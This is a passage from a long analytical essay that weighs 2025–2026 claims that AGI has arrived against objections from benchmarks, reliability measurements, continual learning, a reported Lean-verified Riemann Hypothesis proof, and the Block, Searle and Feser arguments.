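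Someone could test Cowen's claim that o3 beat the experts by asking judges to rate answers from o3 and from specialists to a few hundred questions like these, without knowing who wrote which. Poor ratings for o3 would refute that claim. It's harder to say what would refute his claim that o3 is AGI. He had already accepted that simple questions could defeat it, so one more wouldn't change his mind, and he named no failure that would. A reader who had expected more of AGI could get the same answers from o3 and conclude that it isn't AGI.

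In a July 2025 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), Cowen repeated that AGI was already here "by the original definition". The phrase could refer to either Gubrud's definition or Legg and Goertzel's.

Ethan Mollick was less sure about the same model that same week. Willison (2025) quotes him saying that he didn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, given the trouble with definitions. He suggested calling them "Jagged AGI", because they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but so unreliable that it often took a human expert to find out where they could be trusted. In November 2026 he still described Claude Fable 5.2 as only "almost" AGI.

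Altman has given several answers on whether AGI has arrived. In January 2025, amid rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he wrote on X that it had not (Fortune, 2025). About a year later he told Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." He later called this a spiritual statement, not a literal one (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants*). He also said that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" (extract in techyes, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). Later that month he told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*, 2026). On another occasion he said that AGI might already have "whooshed by" (Windows Central). By early September he was calling it an "irrelevant marketing term" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is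 here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

If Altman meant the Forbes remark literally, he came close to refuting it himself by saying that breakthroughs were still missing. Nobody could refute the spiritual version, because it isn't clear what it asserts. Satya Nadella, CEO of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, told Forbes that he didn't think they were anywhere close to AGI, and that it wasn't up to him or Altman to declare it.

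### Three working definitions

Critics can object to a claim based on a working definition of AGI by showing that no system meets the definition, or by accepting that one does and arguing that the definition is a poor one.

Kazemi posted his claim on X a few days after OpenAI released the full version of o1. *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) quotes the post at length. He thought that OpenAI had already achieved AGI and that o1 made this clearer, because OpenAI's models were "better than most humans at most tasks". He also replied to people who say that language models can only follow recipes. He wrote that nobody can explain what a trillion-parameter network can learn, and that the scientific method is itself a recipe of observing, hypothesising and verifying.

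That reply is weaker than it looks. If nobody knows what such a network can learn, we can't know that it has learned to form good hypotheses. A person can also recite the three steps of the scientific method without being good at science.

Al-Sibai, who covered the post for Futurism, expected critics to call the definition convenient and unconventional. It resembles the common standard of matching people at cognitive tasks, but it is convenient because it compares the system with most humans. Most people can't program or read a contract in Portuguese, so a system could beat them at both and still do both badly. "Levels of AGI" avoids this problem by comparing systems with skilled adults. Kazemi's claim can at least be tested, by giving a broad list of tasks to o1 and a random sample of adults and counting the tasks on which o1 beats most of them. People would then disagree about which tasks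 belong on the list, and whether to include physical ones such as tying shoelaces.

Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published *2026: This is AGI* on 14 January 2026 (Bruce, 2026). They define AGI as "the ability to figure things out". A person who can do this has some knowledge, can reason with it, and keeps trying until something works. According to the essay, language models got the knowledge from training and the ability to reason with o1, but the persistence came only a few weeks before publication, with long-horizon agents that work through a task over many steps and correct their own mistakes.

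Their main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, where job titles don't show who is good at the work, so it turns to videos of conference talks. It finds more than 50 speakers and looks for those with an active following on Twitter. Then it checks who has been posting less lately, which sometimes means a person is losing interest in their job. After 31 minutes it has drafted an email to one woman.

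The example makes "figuring things out" clearer than the definition does, because the agent changes its approach when the first search fails, without being told to. But the story ends before the founder learns whether the woman would be good at the job or wants it, and she may have been posting less for another reason, such as a holiday.

The essay says that generally intelligent people can work on their own for hours and that agents can now do the same, but near the end it tells founders that today's agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. It forecasts that agents will manage a full day of an expert's work by 2028, but that forecast can't support a claim about January 2026.

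A fairer test would give agents and experienced staff a few hundred open-ended assignments and count how many each group finished without someone stepping in to help. The essay sets no pass mark for such a test. It says that its writers, as investors, lack the "moral authority" to propose a technical definition, and that their own definition won't settle any philosophical debates.

In March 2026, Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. His definition is the most concrete of the three. According to R&D World, his standard was an AI agent that makes an app which goes viral, is briefly worth a billion dollars and then "kind of dies away". To show that a system had met this standard, someone would have to name the app, establish what it was worth and show that people hadn't made the important decisions.

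Even a confirmed case of an agent making a billion-dollar app would be weak evidence of general intelligence. Viral success depends a good deal on luck, and if agents release enough apps, one may catch on. Failure wouldn't prove much either, since almost no one has made such an app.

Huang conceded in the same conversation that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero. That matters for the economic standard in OpenAI's charter, but less for definitions that compare a machine with one person, because 100,000 people picked at random probably couldn't build Nvidia either.

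The AGI Society pointed out that Huang gave no definition of AGI when he wrote in September that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. This conflicts with his March declaration if he meant the same thing by AGI both times, since AGI couldn't arrive in September if it already existed in March. He may have raised his standard in between, or he may have used "arrived" loosely to praise an important customer's product.

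### Brockman, from "80%" to "we're there"

Brockman's personal judgement is easier to examine than Altman's because a few months earlier he had described the AGI he expected. In the spring he estimated that AI was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World, and he expected AGI within a couple of years. Its abilities would still be jagged, but the floor would be high enough for it to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

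One of Sequoia's partners then asked Brockman whether he agreed with the firm's claim that AGI was functionally here. This was at a conference the firm held on 20 April, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*. In the transcript *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he answered that "we're about 80% of the way there", but he didn't say what the percentage measured. He added that OpenAI had a formal definition of AGI, but that everyone had their own intuitions about it.

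Brockman told the audience about one of his engineers, who had got no value from several earlier versions of GPT-5. The engineer had written a design document for a complicated piece of systems work that he meant his team to do the following week. He gave it to the model instead and went to sleep. By morning the model had written the program, noticed that it was slow, found the slow parts, and improved it several times. This impressive result shows how good the model could be at its best, but Brockman's standard for AGI concerned its floor, meaning how badly it does on the tasks it handles worst.

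Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that he said at the Astra briefing on 3 September, "For me personally, I do think we're there". According to Constantin, he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. If he was still using the standard he used in the spring, he was claiming that Astra could do almost any intellectual task at a computer.

He did have a reason to think the floor had risen. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he explained that agents used to need a specially written connector for each program and couldn't use the many programs that had no way to attach one. A model that can read the screen and work the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program a person can.

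However, an agent that can open a program may not do good work in it. A critic could refute the claim by finding a fair number of ordinary office tasks that Astra can't do reliably. OpenAI's reported score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, suggests that such tasks exist, although benchmark designers tend to choose hard tasks.

### Most people's threshold

Brockman told Stratechery that "we're into the AGI era now". He said that somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one, "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

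Someone who reports that a system passed a test has to name the system, the test, the passing standard and the result, so that a doubter can repeat the test. Brockman doesn't settle on a system or name a test. His standard is the opinion of "most people", and he uses the future tense. His sentence would fit AGI arriving with the previous model, before the Astra launch, or with the next one, after September, so a listener can't conclude from it that Astra is AGI.

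A survey could make the claim testable. Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 adults to write down what a machine would have to do before they called it AGI, and testers then check each model against the answers. If the previous model satisfies 300 people, Astra 450 and the next model 620, Brockman is right, even though Astra fell short for most of them. If the next model satisfies only 480, he is wrong. He cited no such survey. People may also raise their requirements as they get used to the models, in which case the result would depend on when the firm surveyed them.

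Earlier in the interview, Brockman had praised Alan Turing for replacing the question of what intelligence is with a test of whether a person can tell a machine from a human in conversation. Brockman proposed no comparable test for AGI, which he called "this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but that it hadn't happened that way.

Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when his interviewer suggested that AGI might mean a model that learns continuously. He replied that the real question is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to that person's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself. This criterion could be tested, but he didn't claim that Astra met it.

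At the press briefing he said that if people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, the answer will be "about this time", and perhaps this model. That prediction would turn out false if people in 2028 or 2029 generally dated AGI to some other time, or still thought that it hadn't come. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, noticed that Brockman and Altman were both already describing the moment in hindsight, and doubted that everything would change at a single moment.

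Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had made a similar claim a month before Astra. Achiam and Jaffee (2026), in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*, discuss whether society has already entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, and why the biggest changes may come gradually. This version is even harder to refute, because Achiam would expect life to seem much the same at this stage. No one could check it until he said which changes should be visible by what date, perhaps in employment or in the number of drugs that reach patients.

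Claiming that a system is AGI is also different from claiming that an era has begun. Cowen thought that o3 was AGI, but he also thought that AGI is "not much of a social event" and didn't expect share prices to move much, so on his view AGI can arrive without starting an era. Brockman's view allows the era to start before anyone knows which model was AGI.

### What OpenAI put in writing

OpenAI's documents are more cautious about AGI than its president. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents Astra as the most intelligent and best aligned model in the world, then covers the fields in which it leads and the benchmarks on which it scores at or near the maximum. "Most intelligent" is a comparison with other models, so it would be true of the best model in any year, whether or not that model was AGI.

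OpenAI didn't officially call Astra AGI, as Android Authority noted. When asked at the briefing whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and no longer triggered anything in a contract. Before OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal in April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments under it would have ended when OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI, according to Tech Trenches.

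On the day of the launch, OpenAI formally said that Astra had crossed a threshold for hacking ability rather than general intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Arbisoft's *Are We Really Entering the AGI Era With GPT-6 Astra?* points out that the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's risks, opens with this finding.

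Fried explains that a model at the critical level can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to add safety tests once it saw that the model might reach that level, and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI both wrote and applied the threshold, so the finding isn't independent. But an outside expert with access to the full model could check the finding by using the model to look for vulnerabilities.

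## The reply that present systems still lack essential abilities

A critic can answer the claim that AGI has arrived by naming something that ordinary people can do and the best AI models can't. Testers can check this objection, but it can go out of date within months, so it matters when the critic made it and which models they had in mind.

### Marcus's list of 2023

About a week after Noema published Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay, Marcus and Ernie Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accused them of lowering the standard for AGI in a reply titled *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). Marcus and Davis agreed that it was interesting how many tasks a model trained to predict the next word could do, but argued that technologies often have unplanned uses, which don't make them AGI. For example, engineers designed graphics chips for video games,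 and the chips later proved good for mining cryptocurrency.

Marcus and Davis also listed failures of the 2023 models. The models couldn't count or multiply five-digit numbers, and they couldn't reliably work out family relationships or follow the rules of chess, even though their training text presumably explained all of these. They made things up in biographies and planned poorly. They couldn't competently read a full-length book or cross-examine a hostile witness, and nobody had seen them drive a car as well as the average adult.

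Several of these failures have since disappeared. In tests from 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, including arithmetic, and for reading and writing. Newer models also plan well enough to work through unfamiliar games. But GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at retrieving what it knows, which includes not making things up. Both scored 4 out of 10. Companies such as Waymo now run driverless cars, but they built those systems for driving, so the cars don't support the claim that a language model is AGI. Progress on chess rules and family relationships is harder to judge, because a general reasoning score doesn't show how a model does at either.

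One of Marcus and Davis's arguments doesn't depend on any particular failure of current models. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had written that these models already had the most important parts of AGI. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know which parts are most important until someone has built the whole thing, which still seems right.

### A score out of 100

The 2025 tests come from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), an attempt to replace lists like Marcus's with a fixed standard. Marcus was one of its 33 authors. The paper requires an AGI to do at least as well as a well-educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities. It bases this standard on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many kinds of mental test and grouping abilities whose scores tended to rise and fall together. Most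 of the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the theory.

The definition divides intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI. Each domain is split into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, gives 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. The paper describes the kinds of task but doesn't fix a set of questions, so anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but leaves more to the tester's judgement.

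| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts that most educated people have met | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2 | 4 |
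| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information after a task | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate recall, without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total doubled between the two models, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. The tasks in that domain include remembering the gist of a story and applying a user's correction over time without a reminder. A model with full marks in every other domain and none in memory storage would still score 90. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide a weak domain.

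The table is not evidence about the newest models, because in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra came out the following month.

It's also uncertain whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine. A person who does well on one mental test usually does well on others, so a few tests can indicate a wide range of abilities. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that on a set of four AI benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64 per cent after reasoning models were introduced. A model's score on one of these tests now predicts its score on another less well. This doesn't support the claims that AGI has arrived, because it makes a high score as hard to interpret as a low one.

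*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it. A model that can do every task on the list when asked might still be unable to decide what to do next, so two testers could reasonably disagree about whether it passes.

### Reliability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model's chance of success drops to 50 or 80 per cent. In 2026 METR estimated these lengths for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50 per cent and about 3 hours for 80 per cent. The 16-hour figure is a minimum because METR considers its current tasks unsuitable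 for measuring anything longer.

The model had at least a 50 per cent chance of finishing work that takes a skilled person 16 hours, or two working days, but an 80 per cent chance only on work that takes about three hours or less. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives a steeper drop, from 12 hours at 50 per cent to 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

Even 80 per cent is too low for many jobs. Suppose a job consists of five tasks in a row, the model has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each, and one failure ruins the result. The chance of finishing the job is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. The chance is often higher in real jobs, because an agent can notice a mistake and go back, but the calculation shows why a model can do very well in a demonstration and still need a supervisor.

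A defender of the arrival claims can fairly point out that people fail at long tasks too. The right comparison is with skilled people's success rate on the same work, not with perfection. That weakens the objection if the standard is matching people, but OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard.

### Everyday and physical competence

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age a few days after the Astra launch that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He gave no example. He is probably right, but adults fail at some trivial things too, and a single odd failure would matter much less than how often Astra fails at things people need done.

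The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own results for Astra as 72.6 per cent on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 吴 (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam as a test of complex professional tasks and AutomationBench as closer to real office procedures. 吴 concludes that Astra can approach or surpass people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still often fails when the work is long and the goal is vague.

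Astra's 72.6 per cent on OSWorld may be higher than the share of tasks it finished, because a test of this kind can give partial credit or count only finished tasks. An agent that gets nine of the ten steps in booking a trip right might earn 90 per cent in partial credit and zero for full completion. The AGI Society doesn't specify in its list which kind of score it reports. If the score includes partial credit, Astra finished less than 72.6 per cent of the tasks, and an employer would want to know the share it finished.

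虎嗅网 also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. New shops with human managers lose money too, so the loss alone isn't strong evidence. The unpaid rent is better evidence, because a manager doesn't need special expertise to know that the rent is due.

Todd mentions in *Do we already have AGI?* that the models can't make a sandwich. That counts against an arrival claim only if the definition of AGI includes physical skills, as Wozniak's coffee test does. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave them out because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Todd also wrote that frontier models couldn't beat a children's Pokémon game and were weaker than human experts at novel research. The claim about research has since become much harder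 to maintain.

### Learning from little data

Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. He would expect it to be more compact than a person and to have read far less, yet to learn and reason much better. That standard is higher than human ability, so a machine could match people at everything and still not meet it. A weaker version of his objection is harder to answer, since children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model.

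Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence on the other side, because that benchmark measures how much experience a system needs to learn something new. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system takes in each unfamiliar game with the number people take. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet expected any rapid improvement to represent real progress towards AGI.

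Within months, Astra raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and took 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the number of actions matters because a system that finishes a game only after thousands of attempts has not shown that it learns quickly.

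A game takes many separate requests to the model. The two scores differ because the adapter preserves Astra's reasoning between requests and compresses earlier material so that the model can keep using what it found out. 吴 argues that this is not simply cheating, since real AI products come with memory and tools. In 吴's view, 62.7 per cent is closer to a measure of the model, while 99.9 per cent measures a whole system that OpenAI has optimised.

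The 62.7 per cent figure is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival's model, because the conditions are the same for both, but 99.9 per cent is better for judging whether any existing system can learn these games, since people remember what they tried a minute ago and it would be strange to forbid a machine to do so.

Neither score fully answers Bach. Astra learned each game from little experience, but only after training on a vast amount of other material. A defender could reply that people also start with a large inheritance from evolution. Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether the standard concerns what a system can learn now or how it became able to learn it. The games are also a narrow sample. Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers a specific part of intelligence. Live Science describes its puzzles as closed and deterministic, meaning that the same action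 always has the same result, whereas a new employee's first week is open-ended and unpredictable.

### Originality and the mathematics of November 2026

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do on his own, though it worked faster. He thought it still lacked a creative spark.

Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, doesn't refute him. The AGI Society gives the score as 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI rounds to 98. But the problems have an answer key, so somebody has already solved them. An unsolved problem, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, is a better test of originality.

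Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs for which it returns zero) determine how far the number of primes below a given value strays from a standard estimate. Under the hypothesis, every zero has a real part of exactly one half, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that if the hypothesis is true, the primes stray from the estimate as little as possible.

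On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an unreleased version of Claude over about six weeks. He published it as some 17 million lines of code in Lean, with no conventional paper. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand.

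A machine check can still mislead people if the code proves something other than the intended theorem. In this case, a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on it more than a year before the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

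A checking program could also contain a bug, so the verifiers used several checkers. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled, and that its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

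This is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but mathematicians don't yet fully understand why. Alpöge has acknowledged that he hadn't mastered all the mathematics before releasing the proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the code to 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein has begun to write explanations. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", and the institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

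The checks also can't show how much of the proof was Claude's work. Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the subject. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He works for the company that makes Claude, and the company floated on the stock market in the same week. His account may well be accurate, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the theorem.

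The other results from that month vary a good deal in how well anyone has checked them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes several:

- Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Anthropic's paper acknowledged that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the informal claims.
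- Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, worked with Astra on defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points. Craig supplied a strategy and Astra led the detailed proof work. He called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".
- Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and a researcher at OpenAI, worked with Astra on a quantum theory of gravity. Nobody has verified it, and other physicists dispute it.

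OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes proof also remained less securely checked than the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Інститут Клея не вирішив, чи дати $1 млн за розв’язання гіпотези Рімана*, which relays a BBC report.

If Alpöge's account is even roughly right, AI can do more than speed up work that a competent person could do anyway, since mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years. Goertzel was talking about Astra, not the unreleased Claude, so he may have been right about the system he had used. But the gap he described doesn't seem to be a permanent feature of language models.

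Originality in mathematics doesn't guarantee originality elsewhere. The 26 November issue of the newsletter thezvi covered the Riemann proof with enthusiasm but described AIs as still "remarkably bad" at writing. It quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave several models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked them to predict what came next. She found it very hard to get good prose out of any of them. Models can use a proof assistant to check immediately whether a step in a proof works, but there is no comparable program for judging whether a scene is good.

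### Continual learning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares using current AI to working with a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it's "always their first day at the job", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports. A model may learn a great deal during a conversation, but its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change. Bubeck made the same complaint about GPT-4 in 2023, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for memory storage in 2025.

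虎嗅网 reports that on unfamiliar tasks, Astra invented its own notation to keep track of what it was learning and was more efficient than the median person. But it discarded the notation after each task, so it couldn't build on it in the next one.

Developers have partly solved this by letting the model write notes to itself and read them later. Brockman regards the difference between writing notes and changing the model's weights as a detail, and for facts he is probably right. A note that the client closes its books in March works as well as a memory of it. He is less clearly right about skills, because someone who has read a page of notes about a ledger program isn't necessarily as good with it as someone who has used it for a year. Notes also pile up, and the system has to find the right one when it needs it.

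Developers also train new models every few months, and a new model may have information that the old one lacked. But the developer chooses what to train it on, and the training data is unlikely to include the habits of one accounting firm's clients.

### Whether human failings answer the objection

Chen and colleagues generally reply to objections like these by pointing out that people have gaps too. This reply works well against some of the objections. People make mistakes, so occasional errors don't rule out general intelligence. Most people have never had an original mathematical idea, and many couldn't write a good detective story, so a model doesn't need to do either to be generally intelligent.

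The comparison with human specialists works less well for continual learning, because almost everyone has that ability. A physicist who can't translate Portuguese has specialised in something else, but she can still learn a new colleague's name and where the office keeps the paper. Lacking this ability is neither an ordinary human weakness nor a result of specialising.

The defenders have one good counterexample. Some people with brain damage can't form lasting new memories of facts and events, yet they can talk, reason and use much of what they learned before the injury. Nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. So a lack of continual learning doesn't settle whether a system has general intelligence in Chen and colleagues' sense.

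But such patients usually can't hold a demanding job without help, so the example gives little support to the claim that present systems meet stricter definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills, Shanahan defines AGI by what a system can learn, and Hendrycks and colleagues assign a tenth of their points to memory storage. The charter's definition doesn't mention memory, but it would be hard to outperform people at most jobs without remembering what happened the week before.

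An employer could test whether an agent can learn a job well enough by keeping notes by giving it and a new clerk the same unfamiliar work for three months, with the same corrections from the same manager. The clerk would probably make many mistakes in the first week and few in the twelfth. If the agent's mistakes fell as quickly, and it could handle new cases as well as the ones its manager had corrected, it wouldn't matter much that it kept what it had learned in notes.

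## The reply that behaviour cannot establish intelligence

Some critics would deny that an agent was intelligent even if it passed that three-month trial and every other test anyone could devise, because they object to inferring intelligence from performance alone. When a commenter at Daily Nous asked one of them, Tim Maudlin, whether results alone could ever persuade him, he replied, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not."

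Critics often combine this objection with complaints about what models get wrong, but a better model could resolve only the complaints. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a letter that Nature published soon after Chen and colleagues' Comment, consists mostly of such complaints. Marcus introduces a longer version, written with two colleagues, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where he contrasts benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Flexibility shows in behaviour, so a flexible enough system would meet Marcus's standard, but it wouldn't satisfy Maudlin.

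### Two thought experiments

Maudlin relies on an example from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined a machine built to pass a test in which a judge converses with it by typing for a fixed time, say an hour. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that would fit into the hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with that remark and returns the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that starts with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine could talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour, but it would only be looking up replies, and the intelligence in them would be the programmers'.

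Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and took 30 turns, the list would need 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin is right that the size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour. If such a machine is possible in principle, intelligence must depend on how a system arrives at its answers as well as on how good they are.

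Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The impossible size of Block's list helps the other side a little, because a model with a trillion internal numbers can't store 10⁹⁰ replies and so must be working out many of its answers somehow. Block's example gives us a reason to look inside the model, but we can't infer from it what we'll find.

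John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is meant to show that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters in the rulebook by their shapes and passes out the characters it prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. He has done everything a computer would do in running the same program, so Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) but no semantics (a grasp of what the symbols mean).

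The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and still not understand Chinese. But this doesn't show that the process he carries out lacks understanding, any more than a single brain cell's inability to understand Chinese shows that a person can't speak it.

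*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* points out that Searle was writing about programs with explicit rules, and that a language model contains no readable rulebook for conversation. I don't think this exempts language models from his argument, because they run as arithmetic on ordinary computers. The man in Searle's room could in principle do the multiplications by hand from a very long book of numbers, and he would understand no more Chinese than before. The article itself suggests that Searle's problem returns if competent use of language requires contact with the world, which a system that learned only how words are distributed would lack.

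### Feser's answer to the Comment

Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, applies Searle's distinction to Chen and colleagues. He begins *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) with their definition of general intelligence in terms of cognitive tasks. He argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence", and that it is too broad to separate intelligence from a good imitation. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to show that he hasn't dug up pyrite, even if he has found gold.

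Feser's third complaint is that the definition lists the effects of intelligence but not what intelligence is. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemistry, but those properties aren't what makes it water. In the same way, he says, people can do mathematics and science because they can form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He uses "intelligence" to mean those capacities.

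His main objection is therefore that the Turing test concerns what would lead us to judge that a machine is intelligent, whereas the question is what would make it intelligent. He thinks the Comment's accumulating evidence amounts to the same test.

The gold example gives Feser less support than he needs. People could identify gold by comparing it with clear samples long before anyone knew about atoms, and Chen and colleagues judge new cases the same way. But telling gold from pyrite took tests that pyrite fails, and chemists eventually explained the difference by what the two are made of. Feser can reasonably ask for something similar for intelligence.

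Feser also claims to know already that the models aren't intelligent, which is much harder to defend. He compares them to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. However convincing their tricks are, we know they aren't doing real magic, because they use sleight of hand and illusion. He says a computer's method is to process symbols according to their physical properties. The letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a program that tracks the letters can write like someone who has the concept. In his view, more data would only improve the imitation. He therefore treats the matter as a conceptual point about the method, not as a choice between intelligence and mimicry as explanations of the evidence.

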